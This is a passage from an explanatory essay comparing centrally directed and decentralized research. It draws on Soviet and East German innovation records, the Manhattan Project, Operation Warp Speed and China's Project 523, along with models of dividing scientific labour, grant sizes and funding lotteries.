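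If nobody could discover the expense until after development, the planner would be right to spend the last $50 million, because a commitment to stop would increase its loss from $30 million to $50 million. The soft budget constraint is therefore a strong argument against a single funder whose researchers have their own interests, but a much weaker one against an agent whose parts report honestly and have the same goal.

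## What do the records of centrally directed and decentralized research show?

The theory of the soft budget constraint predicts that a single funder will do worst where nobody can judge projects beforehand. The socialist economies used central funding for much of the twentieth century. In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), Kornai listed 87 major civilian innovations since 1917, including the microprocessor, the mobile phone and the tea bag, and found that no socialist country had pioneered any of them. Socialist countries were often slow to copy them too. The Soviet Union began making polystyrene 25 to 29 years after the first country to do so, though it was only six years behind in silicon polymers.

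Kornai calls his selection of innovations arbitrary. It leaves out military and medical ones and leans towards consumer goods, which Soviet planners treated as a low priority. It also lists the Comet, the first jet airliner, as American, although the British company de Havilland built it. This doesn't affect the total for market economies, because Britain was one too.

A different list would have included some socialist entries. In 1954, Soviet engineers at Obninsk connected the first nuclear power station to an electricity grid. The Soviet surgeon Gavriil Ilizarov invented a metal frame for mending and lengthening bones, which Western hospitals began using in the 1980s.

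How surprising it is that none of the 87 innovations came from a socialist country depends on the share one would expect. If each had a 10 percent chance of coming from one, the chance of none doing so would be 0.9⁸⁷, or about one in 10,000. If the expected share were 3 percent, the chance would be about 7 percent. A low expected share is reasonable here because the Soviet Union was the only large socialist economy until the late 1940s, and its citizens had little money to spend on new household goods. The list is good evidence that central planning did not produce its share of new consumer products, but it can't show which feature of the system was responsible.

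### Germany under two systems

Germany offers a closer comparison because its eastern and western regions had similar rates of patenting before the Allies divided the country. *Historical Legacies of Regional Innovation Activity* (Fritsch, Greve and Wyrwich, 2024) compares the two parts from 1877 to 2014, excluding Berlin.

| Patents per 10,000 people | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| 1989, as filed | about 4 | 2.75 |
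| 1989, adjusted | 0.60 | 2.75 |
| 1991 | 0.31 | 2.14 |

Socialist East Germany had a higher patenting rate than West Germany in the raw figures for 1989. But West German inventors paid a fee to file a patent, while East German inventors received a reward for filing one. To correct for this, Fritsch and his co-authors estimate East Germany's total from the patents its inventors filed internationally, assuming that these made up the same share of all patents as in West Germany. This cuts the East German rate by 85 percent.

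The adjustment probably goes too far. Hipp, Jindra and Medase (2024), in *Overcoming barriers to technology transfer*, point out that filing at a Western patent office cost East Germany scarce foreign currency, so it rarely filed there. Some inventions that a West German firm would have patented abroad therefore went without foreign patents for reasons unrelated to their quality. The true figure lies between 0.60 and 4, a range too wide to show how far behind the East was.

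The figures for 1991 are directly comparable, and they show the East at about 14.5 percent of the western level. By then reunification had abruptly exposed eastern firms to western competition and many had closed, so the low figure reflects that collapse as well as the 40 years before it.

East and West Germany also differed in more than how they organized research. The Soviet Union dismantled and removed eastern factories after the war. About a quarter of the East's population left for the West before the border closed in 1961, and between 9 and 13 percent of its firms moved there. Western countries also restricted exports of advanced technology to the East.

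The gap then widened under a single set of laws, from about 1.8 patents per 10,000 people in 1991 to 4.3 in 2014, even though the German government spent heavily on research in the East. Losing people, firms and experience in newer fields can evidently hold a region back for decades. *Socialist Legacy, Cooperation, and Innovation*, which covers regions across Europe, attributes about 70 percent of socialism's effect on patenting to lower-quality government and weaker trust between people. Both would hamper research regardless of how many funders a country had.

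Hipp and colleagues asked whether East German inventions were useful. They matched patents to ten industrial sectors for each year from 1970 to 1989, giving 200 observations, and measured each sector's productivity, meaning the output that its labour, capital and materials did not explain. In the East, 10 percent more patents was associated with about 0.4 percent higher productivity three years later. For patents accumulated over five years, the figure was about 1.1 percent. They also found positive effects in West Germany.

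This is evidence against the idea that East German inventors filed worthless patents for the reward. But the method compares sectors and years within one economy, so it doesn't show that the East's inventions were as good as the West's. Some of the knowledge was also stolen. Hipp and her co-authors cite earlier work finding that industrial espionage substantially narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with the West.

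The optics company Carl Zeiss allows an even narrower comparison, because the division of Germany split it into an eastern firm in Jena and a western one in Oberkochen. Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander compared the two firms' patents from 1950 to 1990. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the firms' technological achievements were highly correlated and that the eastern firm did not lag behind. Its trouble was that planners made it spread into many fields, including some in which it knew it had already failed.

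East German research also followed the West's direction. In 1989, East and West Germany's shares of patents across 743 technical classes had a correlation of about 0.6. Fritsch and colleagues attribute this partly to the countries' shared past and partly to East German leaders, who pushed scientists to catch up with West Germany. East Germany's independent research system could have explored what the West had neglected, but planners mostly used it to repeat what Western firms had already shown to be possible.

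### Inventions that factories did not want

Socialist countries did not lack inventors. Cook notes in *The Anomaly of Private Property in the Soviet Union* that foreign patent offices granted thousands of patents to Soviet citizens between 1924 and 1991. Over the same period, Soviet authorities awarded fewer than 100 patents that gave inventors control of their inventions. East German inventors also gave up control to the state, but could receive a single payment of up to 20 times their salary for an especially valuable invention.

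The difficulty came afterwards, when a factory had to adopt the invention. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained in 1971 that firms shied away from innovation "as the Devil shies away from incense". *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies* (Schroeder, 1989) explains why. Managers' bonuses depended on monthly, quarterly and annual output targets, and missing a target even slightly cost them a lot. Installing a better machine stopped the production line for a time, which put the target at risk. If the machine worked well, planners raised the next target. Managers lost nothing by keeping the old machine, because the factory had guaranteed customers and no competitors.

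Other rules had similar effects. Ministries often chose a manufacturer only after a design was complete, so designers had little contact with the people who would make or use their products. Some design offices earned rewards for the number of designs they produced, which encouraged trivial ones. Factories could charge more for new products, so they made small changes to old ones and called them new. According to Schroeder, Soviet innovations typically took more than twice as long as Western ones to go from discovery to use.

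Kornai describes how Marcell Jánosi, a Hungarian engineer, developed an early small floppy disk in the 1970s. The managers of Hungary's state industry declined to produce it on a large scale, and Jánosi had no rival company or investor to approach. The failure was in selective retention, since variation had already produced the disk.

Central control could also eliminate alternatives before anyone had tested them. Schroeder describes how the Soviet government told each ministry to apply a "uniform technical policy" across its industry. In the late 1960s, for instance, the government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, and several Soviet designs lost support. Copying let the machines run IBM's software, but it tied the industry to a system that was already several years old.

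An earlier case did more damage. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected modern genetics, and in 1948, with Stalin's backing, he had it banned from Soviet research and teaching. The ban lasted in practice until the mid-1960s, so one man's faulty judgment closed the field in a whole country. Genetics continued only abroad, where Lysenko had no authority, and biologists there worked out the structure of DNA and much of the genetic code during those years.

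### Central programmes that worked

The US government was the sole sponsor of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and cost about $2 billion. In 1942, the project's scientific leaders did not know the best way to make the material for a bomb, so they decided to pursue all five methods they had. Three were ways of separating the right kind of uranium, using gaseous diffusion, a centrifuge or electromagnets. The other two made plutonium in different types of reactor, one using graphite and the other heavy water.

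The project soon dropped the centrifuge and kept heavy water only as a reserve. In 1944 it added thermal diffusion, another way of separating uranium. None of the three remaining separation methods was good enough alone at that stage, so the managers used them in sequence. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. A single owner could order this arrangement, which rival companies would have found hard to negotiate.

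The same caution saved the plutonium bomb. The original plan was to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors would start reacting too early in a gun design, and the bomb would fizzle. Since 1943, a small group had been studying a design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The laboratory moved most of its effort to this design and tested it successfully in July 1945. The uranium bomb used the gun design.

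Outsiders also helped start the project. American officials had shown little urgency about a bomb until 1941, when a British committee independently concluded that one was feasible. That conclusion helped persuade the US government to commit to building one.

Other wartime research in the United States came under the Office of Scientific Research and Development, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. The office placed more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies, at a cost of about half a billion dollars. It supported efforts both to produce penicillin from mould and to synthesize it chemically. The chemists failed to find a practical method during the war, but the mould supplied enough penicillin for Allied troops. American researchers tested about 14,000 compounds in the search for malaria drugs.

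Bush's office had its own budget and could support projects that the armed forces did not want. This second source of government money allowed it to develop the DUKW, an amphibious truck that the Army at first saw no need for but later used in large numbers in the Normandy landings.

In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the long-term effects of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which funded research during World War II. Places that received more of its funding in a given technology kept patenting more in that technology until at least the 1970s. This shows that a large central investment can have lasting benefits, but not that central direction was the reason, because universities and private companies did most of the work and chose their own projects again after the war.

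The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up vaccines against COVID-19. The program deliberately backed a portfolio of six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines used messenger RNA, the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines used a harmless virus to deliver a gene, and the Novavax and Sanofi-GSK vaccines contained a manufactured protein. The government ordered doses and paid for factories before the trials had finished, accepting that it would waste some of the money.

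U.S. regulators authorized both RNA vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. They authorized Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February 2021 and Novavax's in 2022, but never authorized the other two. Pairing the vaccines guarded against a mistake by one company or a flaw in one technology. But all six trained the immune system to recognize the same part of the virus, the spike protein, so they would probably all have failed if the spike had been a poor target.

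Warp Speed was good at choosing among existing approaches and funding them quickly, but decentralized research had produced much of their variety. BioNTech and Moderna had spent about a decade on messenger RNA, supported by private investors and some public grants, while neither had a product on the market. A planner in 2010 might reasonably have judged the technology unpromising.

| Programme | Approaches run at the same time | Test of success |
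|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Five routes to bomb material, two bomb designs | A nuclear explosion |
| Wartime penicillin | Mould and chemical synthesis | Enough penicillin that cures infections |
| Operation Warp Speed | Six vaccines, three technologies | Fewer cases in vaccinated volunteers |

Centrally directed research also succeeded in the Soviet Union, which tested an atomic bomb in 1949, launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person in space in 1961. Spies had supplied the American design for the bomb, which removed much of the uncertainty, but the early space programme was largely the work of Soviet engineers.

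Soviet weapons and rocket research was less centralized than the rest of the economy. Separate design bureaus competed for contracts to build fighter aircraft and missiles, and military inspectors could reject poor products, which civilian customers usually could not do. American weapons also set a standard that Soviet ministries could not lower.

But rival projects work badly when each one is so expensive that splitting the budget leaves none with enough money. In the race to the Moon, the United States concentrated on one main plan under NASA, while Soviet leaders divided money and authority between feuding chief designers. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, failed in all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972. Its builders had never fired the complete first stage on the ground, partly to save money.

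### New drugs and China's record

Drug research has high failure rates and a common test, approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes it easier to compare organizations. *Disruptive innovation and R&D ownership structures* follows 271 companies that won approval for at least one new type of molecule between 1998 and 2018. It relates each company's approvals in a given year to the research alliances it had formed with outside firms five to ten years earlier.

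Ten additional alliances were associated with a 1.9 percent higher probability of winning an approval in a given year. For publicly traded companies, the figure was 1.6 percent after adjusting for size, profitability and research spending. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between companies, so it is more informative than simply comparing successful companies with unsuccessful ones.

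A company with a promising line of research may attract more partners, so its later success may owe little to them. Every company in the sample had at least one success, while about 94 percent of the 4,300 companies that worked on new drugs between 1950 and 2008 had none. An alliance brings money, skills and extra projects as well as an independent owner, and the data cannot separate these benefits.

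The earlier version by Guo and colleagues is easier to test. If the main weakness of central funding is that it can't stop bad projects, planned economies should do about as well as others in steel, machine building and chemicals, where research is fairly predictable. The long Soviet delay in polystyrene counts against this. Schroeder cites a study of eight technologies that also counts against it, because the Soviet lag grew in advanced chemicals as well as in computers and electronics. Something besides the difficulty of stopping projects must have held Soviet industry back.

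The final version also states that no company from China or any other present or former socialist economy discovered a new molecule that the FDA approved in those two decades. That claim depends on who gets credit for the discovery. In 2009 the FDA approved Coartem, a malaria treatment sold by the Swiss company Novartis, but Chinese state researchers had discovered both of its active ingredients.

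One of those ingredients came out of Project 523, a secret military programme that China began in 1967 to fight malaria among North Vietnamese soldiers. It involved more than 500 scientists at dozens of institutes. Some looked for synthetic drugs, while others examined traditional remedies. Tu Youyou's team in Beijing considered more than 2,000 herbal preparations and tested about 380 extracts on infected mice. An extract of sweet wormwood gave inconsistent results until Tu read a fourth-century text that described soaking the plant in cold water. She suspected that heat was destroying the active substance, so she extracted it at a lower temperature, and in October 1971 she had a sample that cleared the parasites completely. The substance, artemisinin, is the basis of today's standard malaria treatments.

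China was poor and isolated at the time, and political campaigns had shut down much of its science. The project succeeded with a precise goal, a cheap test on mice and many institutes trying different approaches. It resembled the Manhattan Project more than a Soviet civilian ministry.

China's more recent record is harder to attribute to the state. In November 2019, less than a year after the drug study's data ended, the FDA approved zanubrutinib, a cancer drug discovered in Beijing and developed by BeiGene, a private company with foreign investors. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which tracks highly cited research papers in 64 technologies, ranked China first in three of them for 2003 to 2007 and in 57 for 2019 to 2023. The ranking measures papers rather than products, but a gain of that size is hard to reconcile with the view that a strongly directed system can only imitate.

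In 2015 the Chinese government announced Made in China 2025, a plan to promote advanced industries. Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li examined its effects on listed Chinese companies in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022). The companies the plan targeted received more subsidies for innovation, but Branstetter and Li found little statistical evidence that they became more productive or patented more. The study covers only the plan's first few years, which may be too short a time for research to produce results.

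China also has many funders, since cities and provinces invest in competing companies. When the electric-car maker Nio was running out of cash in 2019, its talks with government-backed investors in Beijing and Huzhou failed. The city of Hefei then led a group that invested 7 billion yuan in 2020, and Nio survived. The state broadly directed the industry, but no single office could block funding for Nio nationwide.

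### Which explanation fits the evidence

Wealth explains part of the socialist countries' poor record, since people with more money buy more new products. It doesn't explain why East Germany fell behind West Germany from a similar starting point, although emigration and the Soviet dismantling of East German industry may account for much of that. The Soviet Union spent a relatively large share of its income on research, so neglect of research doesn't explain its record either.

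Trade barriers added to the Soviet delay after the Western embargo began in the late 1940s, but by then German manufacturers had been making polystyrene for nearly 20 years and the Soviet Union had still not started. Schroeder adds that Soviet factories were slow to start using foreign technology when they could buy it.

The Manhattan Project and Project 523 both succeeded in secret, so secrecy alone did not prevent innovation. Its effect depended on which people it kept from sharing their work. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, let its scientists discuss problems freely with one another. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and divisions between ministries kept research from engineers who could have used it.

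Soviet managers had financial reasons to avoid new methods, and the government's reforms of these incentives in 1965, 1968, 1973 and 1979 had little effect. Higher rewards for innovation did not outweigh the security of guaranteed sales and the risk of missing a target when adopting a new method. The weapons bureaus belonged to the same state but did better, which suggests that a demanding customer and a foreign rival can partly replace domestic competition.

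Nearly all the successes of centrally directed research had a clear goal, but governments tend to centralize research when they already know what they want. People also remember successes more than failures. In 1982, Japan's government began a ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason. The project cost more than 50 billion yen and concentrated on a single style of programming, but the computer industry went in another direction. Japan was a rich market economy with good engineers, so the case suggests that a broad goal and a single approach can cause a central programme to fail even without the other handicaps of Soviet research.

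The effect of having several independent funders is the hardest to isolate, because socialist governments changed ownership, prices, trade and political freedom at the same time. The best evidence comes from cases where one decision-maker hesitated or refused and another went ahead, as with the atomic bomb, the DUKW and Nio. Jánosi's floppy disk is the reverse case. Such stories are biased in favour of independence, because people seldom retell those where the first refusal was right. In Wuhan, a district government backed a chip company called Hongxin, which planned to invest 128 billion yuan but collapsed without producing a chip.

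## How widely should scientific effort be spread?

University scientists mostly choose their own problems, so nobody decides how many of them work on each approach. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a ruler with complete control over scientists would divide the work. He concluded that the ruler would sometimes assign people to an approach that everyone, including them, considered worse. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move a continent. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and they were right that continents move. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if it was unreasonable of them.

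### Ten chemists and two methods

Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. They have two methods, and exactly one of them can work. The favourite is the right one with probability 0.7 and the alternative with probability 0.3. If *n* chemists use the right method, they find the structure with probability $1 - 0.8^n$, so each extra chemist removes a fifth of the remaining chance of failure. With *n* chemists on the favourite, the chance that someone succeeds is

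$$0.7\,(1-0.8^{n}) + 0.3\,(1-0.8^{10-n}).$$

| Chemists on favourite / alternative | Chance that someone succeeds | Chance of the prize for each chemist on the favourite | Chance of the prize for each chemist on the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 62% | 6.2% | 6.0% (for the first to switch) |
| 9 / 1 | 67% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| 7 / 3 | 70% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| 5 / 5 | 67% | 9.4% | 4.0% |

A split of seven and three is best. The first few chemists on the favourite do a lot of good, but the tenth adds less than two percentage points, while the first chemist on the alternative adds six. Kitcher derives the general rule for methods of this kind. If the favourite has prospects $p_1$, the alternative $p_2$, and *k* measures how quickly both respond to extra workers, the best number out of *N* to put on the favourite is

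$$n = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

Here *k* is 0.22, and the formula gives 6.9. Larger communities should divide more evenly, because the second term stays the same as *N* grows. Very small ones should not divide at all. With these numbers, the first four chemists should all work on the favourite, and the fifth is the first who does more good elsewhere.

The last two columns show why the chemists might not divide the work themselves, assuming that one chemist wins a prize for the discovery and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all ten use the favourite, each has a 6.2 percent chance of winning. Anyone who switched would have a 6.0 percent chance, so nobody switches. If the group started with seven on the favourite and three on the other method, the three would switch to the favourite one by one. This is the excessive similarity that Dasgupta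 and Maskin found among competing firms.

Paying chemists for their marginal contributions would solve the problem. A chemist's marginal contribution is the amount by which he or she raises the group's chance of success. With seven chemists on the favourite and three on the alternative, each chemist on the favourite contributes 3.7 percentage points and would contribute only 3.1 on the alternative. Each chemist on the alternative contributes 3.8 and would contribute only 2.9 on the favourite. Nobody gains by moving, so the best split is also stable. As with the firms, though, these contributions are usually hard to measure.

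Kitcher was more interested in cases where ambition helps. Suppose there are 20 chemists instead of ten. If each used the method most likely to be right, all 20 would choose the favourite, and the group would have a 69 percent chance of success. If they cared only about winning the prize, four would choose the alternative because the favourite was so crowded. That would raise the chance to 86 percent, compared with the 90 percent that a ruler could get by assigning eight to the alternative. Selfish scientists therefore sometimes do better as a group than scientists who each follow the evidence.

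### Credit for being first

Real science has something like this prize in the priority rule, which gives the first person to make a discovery nearly all the credit and those close behind little or none. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way to allocate resources among research programmes. He argues that it does this well where a second success adds little. For example, once chemists know the structure of a molecule, finding it again has little value, so the reward sensibly discourages people from joining a programme that will probably finish second.

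Whether the priority rule spreads scientists out enough depends on how a successful group shares the credit. In the example with ten chemists, if one randomly chosen member of the winning group gets the whole prize, all ten stay on the favourite approach, which is not a good division. The rule would do better if credit closely followed each person's contribution.

The rule also has drawbacks that these models leave out. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that it discourages replication, since repeating someone else's experiment earns little credit, and that the case for the rule depends on the unstated assumption that published findings are reliable. In Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom*, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the scientists working on them have the strongest reason to publish before the work is ready. They tested this on protein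 structures, whose quality can be measured objectively. Structures with more potential drew more competition, and researchers finished them faster and less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

### Critical mass

Spreading people out works in the example because the first worker on a method achieves the most. But some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people use them. Kitcher models these with an S-shaped curve, on which progress is slow at first, speeds up as more people join, and slows again as the method reaches its full potential.

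Suppose the ten chemists face the same odds of 0.7 and 0.3, but each method now follows this curve. If a method needs ten people to reach its potential, putting everyone on the likelier method gives a 70 percent chance of success, while a split of seven and three gives only 61 percent. If a method needs only five, the chemists can fully staff both and are certain to succeed, because one of the two must be right.

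Critical mass can also trap a community on one method. Suppose 20 chemists all use the favourite method, and each method needs five people to reach critical mass. Each chemist has a 3.5 percent chance of the prize. Anyone who switched to the alternative alone would have a 3.1 percent chance, so nobody switches. If two switched together, each would have a 5.3 percent chance, and others would follow until six people were using the alternative and success was certain. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors can be useful here, because when a director changes direction, the whole laboratory does too. This is an argument for some central control within laboratories, even when nobody controls the field as a whole.

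Large facilities are an extreme case of critical mass. A half-built particle collider produces no discoveries, so European governments pooled their money at CERN, near Geneva, to build the Large Hadron Collider. Two separate collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors on the shared ring and analysed their own data, so each could check the other's results largely independently. In July 2012, both announced that they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson.

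### Mavericks and followers

Kitcher's chemists know the odds for each method, but scientists usually find out how good an approach is by trying it. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated this in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* with a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square represents an approach to a research topic, and its height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn by using it. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. The simulated scientists start on flat ground and can see only the squares near them.

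Some scientists, called controls, tried to climb while ignoring everyone else. Followers preferred squares that others had already visited, and mavericks preferred squares that nobody had. The mavericks did far better than the others. Ten mavericks took 80 rounds on average to find both peaks, while half of the successful groups of ten controls needed more than 2,500. A group of 400 followers explored 17 percent of the worthwhile squares, but adding ten mavericks raised this to 28 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. They thought the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks, because mavericks probably cost more to support.

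In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found mistakes in the program. A follower was supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than the current one, but the code also allowed squares of equal height. A lone follower on flat ground therefore moved back and forth between the same two squares forever. A different mistake made the controls stand still 98 percent of the time on flat ground.

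With the mistakes corrected, the ranking changed. The table shows groups of 100.

| Strategy | Median rounds to find both peaks | Worthwhile squares explored after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mavericks | 54 | 37% |
| Followers | 52 | 23% |
| Controls, who ignore one another | 41 | 67% |
| Scientists who steer away from near neighbours | 37 | 86% |

Mavericks also stopped helping followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23 percent of the worthwhile squares alone and 21 percent when 50 mavericks joined them, so the mavericks accounted for all the improvement. The scientists in the last row, whom Alexander and colleagues added, all follow one rule that keeps them apart. They have some advantages over the rest, because they keep moving after they reach a peak and occasionally guess the direction of the top. Still, they show that a community can spread out without a mix of different types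 of scientist.

That distinction matters for a single agent running many projects. Its projects would need to explore different places, but they could all follow the same rule to do so. In the simulation, however, every scientist gets a reliable reading of how good a square is. If the agent's projects all shared an error that made a whole hill look flat, spreading them out would not reveal the error.

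The shape of the landscape also affects whether scientists should copy one another, but nobody knows beforehand what shape a new field's landscape has. Alexander and colleagues tried landscapes in which the value of one choice, such as a laboratory technique, depends on many other choices. Copying a colleague's improvement made progress two to five times as fast where similar choices had similar effects, but made almost no difference where the effects of a choice were unpredictable.

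Other researchers have changed the movement rules and got different answers. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built a version in which a mixture of explorers and followers does help, provided the scientists are flexible enough to take up approaches unlike their own. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reproduces Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language, but shows that small changes in the rules can alter those results substantially. The simulations help us see how a community might get stuck, but they are too sensitive to their rules to justify recommending a particular number of mavericks.

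### Can scientists share too much?

Scientists can also give up too early on a good idea because of bad luck. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new drug whose success rate they don't know. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better to them, sees the results, and learns some colleagues' results.

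The danger arises because doctors get evidence about the new drug only when it is prescribed. Prescribing the old drug teaches them nothing new, since everyone already knows how well it works. If all the doctors go back to the old drug, nobody will ever find out that the new one was better.

Suppose the new drug works 50.1 percent of the time, and the doctors think its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. A doctor who is 52 percent confident in it treats 1,000 patients and cures only 480. A result at least that bad has about a one-in-ten chance, and it lowers confidence in the drug to 48 percent, so the doctor stops using it. If every doctor sees every result, the same unlucky batch can persuade many of them at once. In a ring, where each doctor hears only from two neighbours, most never see it. Some of them continue with the new drug and eventually gather enough evidence to persuade the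 rest. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug.

He compared this to the history of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected bacteria, but in 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for them in samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none. Most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and showed that most ulcers are caused by a bacterium Palmer had missed. If a few stubborn researchers had kept looking in the 1950s, they might have found it sooner.

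*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how far the result depends on the numbers Zollman chose. It compared rings with fully connected groups, running at least 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and was gone by 52.5 percent. At 50.1 percent, the new drug looks worse than the old one in nearly half of all batches of 1,000 patients, compared with only about one in 20 at 52.5 percent.

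Larger groups also gained less from isolation. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 50.1 percent, the fully connected group chose the better drug in 99.12 percent of runs, and the ring chose it in all of them. But the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Isolation helps only when evidence is scarce and the options are hard to tell apart, and doctors also need one another's data most under those conditions.

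Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that it would be better to share results while making sure some people keep testing the less popular option. Funders can do this by supporting a few projects that test it. This achieves what Zollman's ring achieved, without the delay. The more reliable lesson from these models is that a community should keep its disagreements going for a while, and withholding information is an inefficient way to do that.

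### Large grants or many small ones

Funders decide how widely to spread effort when they set the size of grants. If doubling a laboratory's money would more than double its discoveries, they should concentrate funds on a few laboratories. If discoveries would less than double, a larger number of smaller grants would produce more in total. For example, if output rose with the 0.7 power of the grant, four grants of $250,000 would produce about 1.5 times as much as one of $1 million.

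Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely for their review *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (2020). Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely, and in many of the empirical studies, output per dollar stayed level or fell as grants grew.

In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared grants from Canada's main science funder with the work that university researchers in three disciplines published over four years. They measured impact by each researcher's number of articles, citations and highly cited articles, and by the citations to their most cited article. Researchers with more money did slightly better on these measures, but the gains shrank as grants grew, so large grants bought less impact per dollar. Researchers whose funding increased did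 not reliably improve afterwards. Because this comparison is with their own earlier records, it doesn't depend on who won large grants in the first place.

Citations may be a poor measure of new ideas, so in *The Effectiveness of Japanese Public Funding to Generate Emerging Topics in Life Science and Medicine* (2023), Ryosuke Ohniwa, Kunio Takeyasu and Aiko Hibino identified keywords that later became common in the life sciences and checked which Japanese grant holders had used them early. Researchers with larger grants produced more of these keywords each, but the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year (roughly $35,000), produced the most per yen. Programmes that gave small amounts to many researchers, including people without outstanding records, did better by this measure than those that concentrated money on an elite.

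None of these studies assigned grants at random. Reviewers give large grants to people they expect to do well, which should make large grants look more effective than they are, so their weak returns are more striking. However, large grants also tend to go to expensive kinds of research, where a paper costs more whoever does the work. Counts of papers and keywords also miss most of the value of a rare breakthrough. Small grants take up more of scientists' time because they have to apply for more of them. Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated in *On the Time Spent Preparing Grant Proposals* (2013) that Australian researchers spent the equivalent of 550 working years on proposals to one medical funder in 2012, and about four out of five proposals failed.

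### Patience and chance

The length of a grant may matter as much as its size. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, chooses people instead of projects and supports them for five years. It usually renews their funding at least once and lets them change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, were typically shorter, and renewal depended on results from a project described in advance.

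Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards but mostly relied on NIH grants. They weighted the second group to match the first on earlier achievements. The institute's scientists went on to publish 39 percent more papers than expected, and 96 percent more that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both successes and failures is consistent with greater risk-taking. Their topics also moved further from their previous work.

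The institute also offers generous funding and prestige, so patience may not explain the whole difference. It may also have picked scientists whose promise doesn't show in their publication records. The result still complicates the case for letting funders stop projects early, because the threat of being stopped discourages scientists from trying work that is likely to look bad at first.

Funders also have to choose among applicants, and reviewers are better at some parts of this than others. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that among more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, even after adjusting for the applicant's record. But when Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers score 25 good NIH applications, the reviewers did not agree about the merits of the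 same application. Reviewers also share some biases. Valdivia (2021), in *A Lottery for the Republic of Science*, notes that an applicant's prestige, past awards and institution affect decisions. In an experiment at a medical school, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 142 evaluators to research proposals and found that the evaluators marked down highly novel ones.

One response is a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund the outstanding ones directly, and leave the rest to chance. The choice among the rest is blind, so proposals that every reviewer would have ranked slightly too low for funding can still win. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. When Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants, 63 percent of the 126 who replied accepted the lottery for these grants, but only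 40 percent wanted one for other grants. Despite hopes that the lottery would save time, most said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications.

In 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation began testing a lottery in a programme for risky ideas, funding some projects chosen by a jury and others drawn at random from the same shortlist. The British Academy began a lottery trial for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences in 2022, and has reported a wider range of successful applicants and institutions. These trials show that lotteries are workable and can change who gets funded, but they have not yet shown that lotteries lead to better discoveries. Measuring that would take many more grants and several more years.

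### AI tools and the range of topics

A new research tool can also change how widely scientists spread their effort. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI as a research tool and found about 311,000, or 0.75 percent of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

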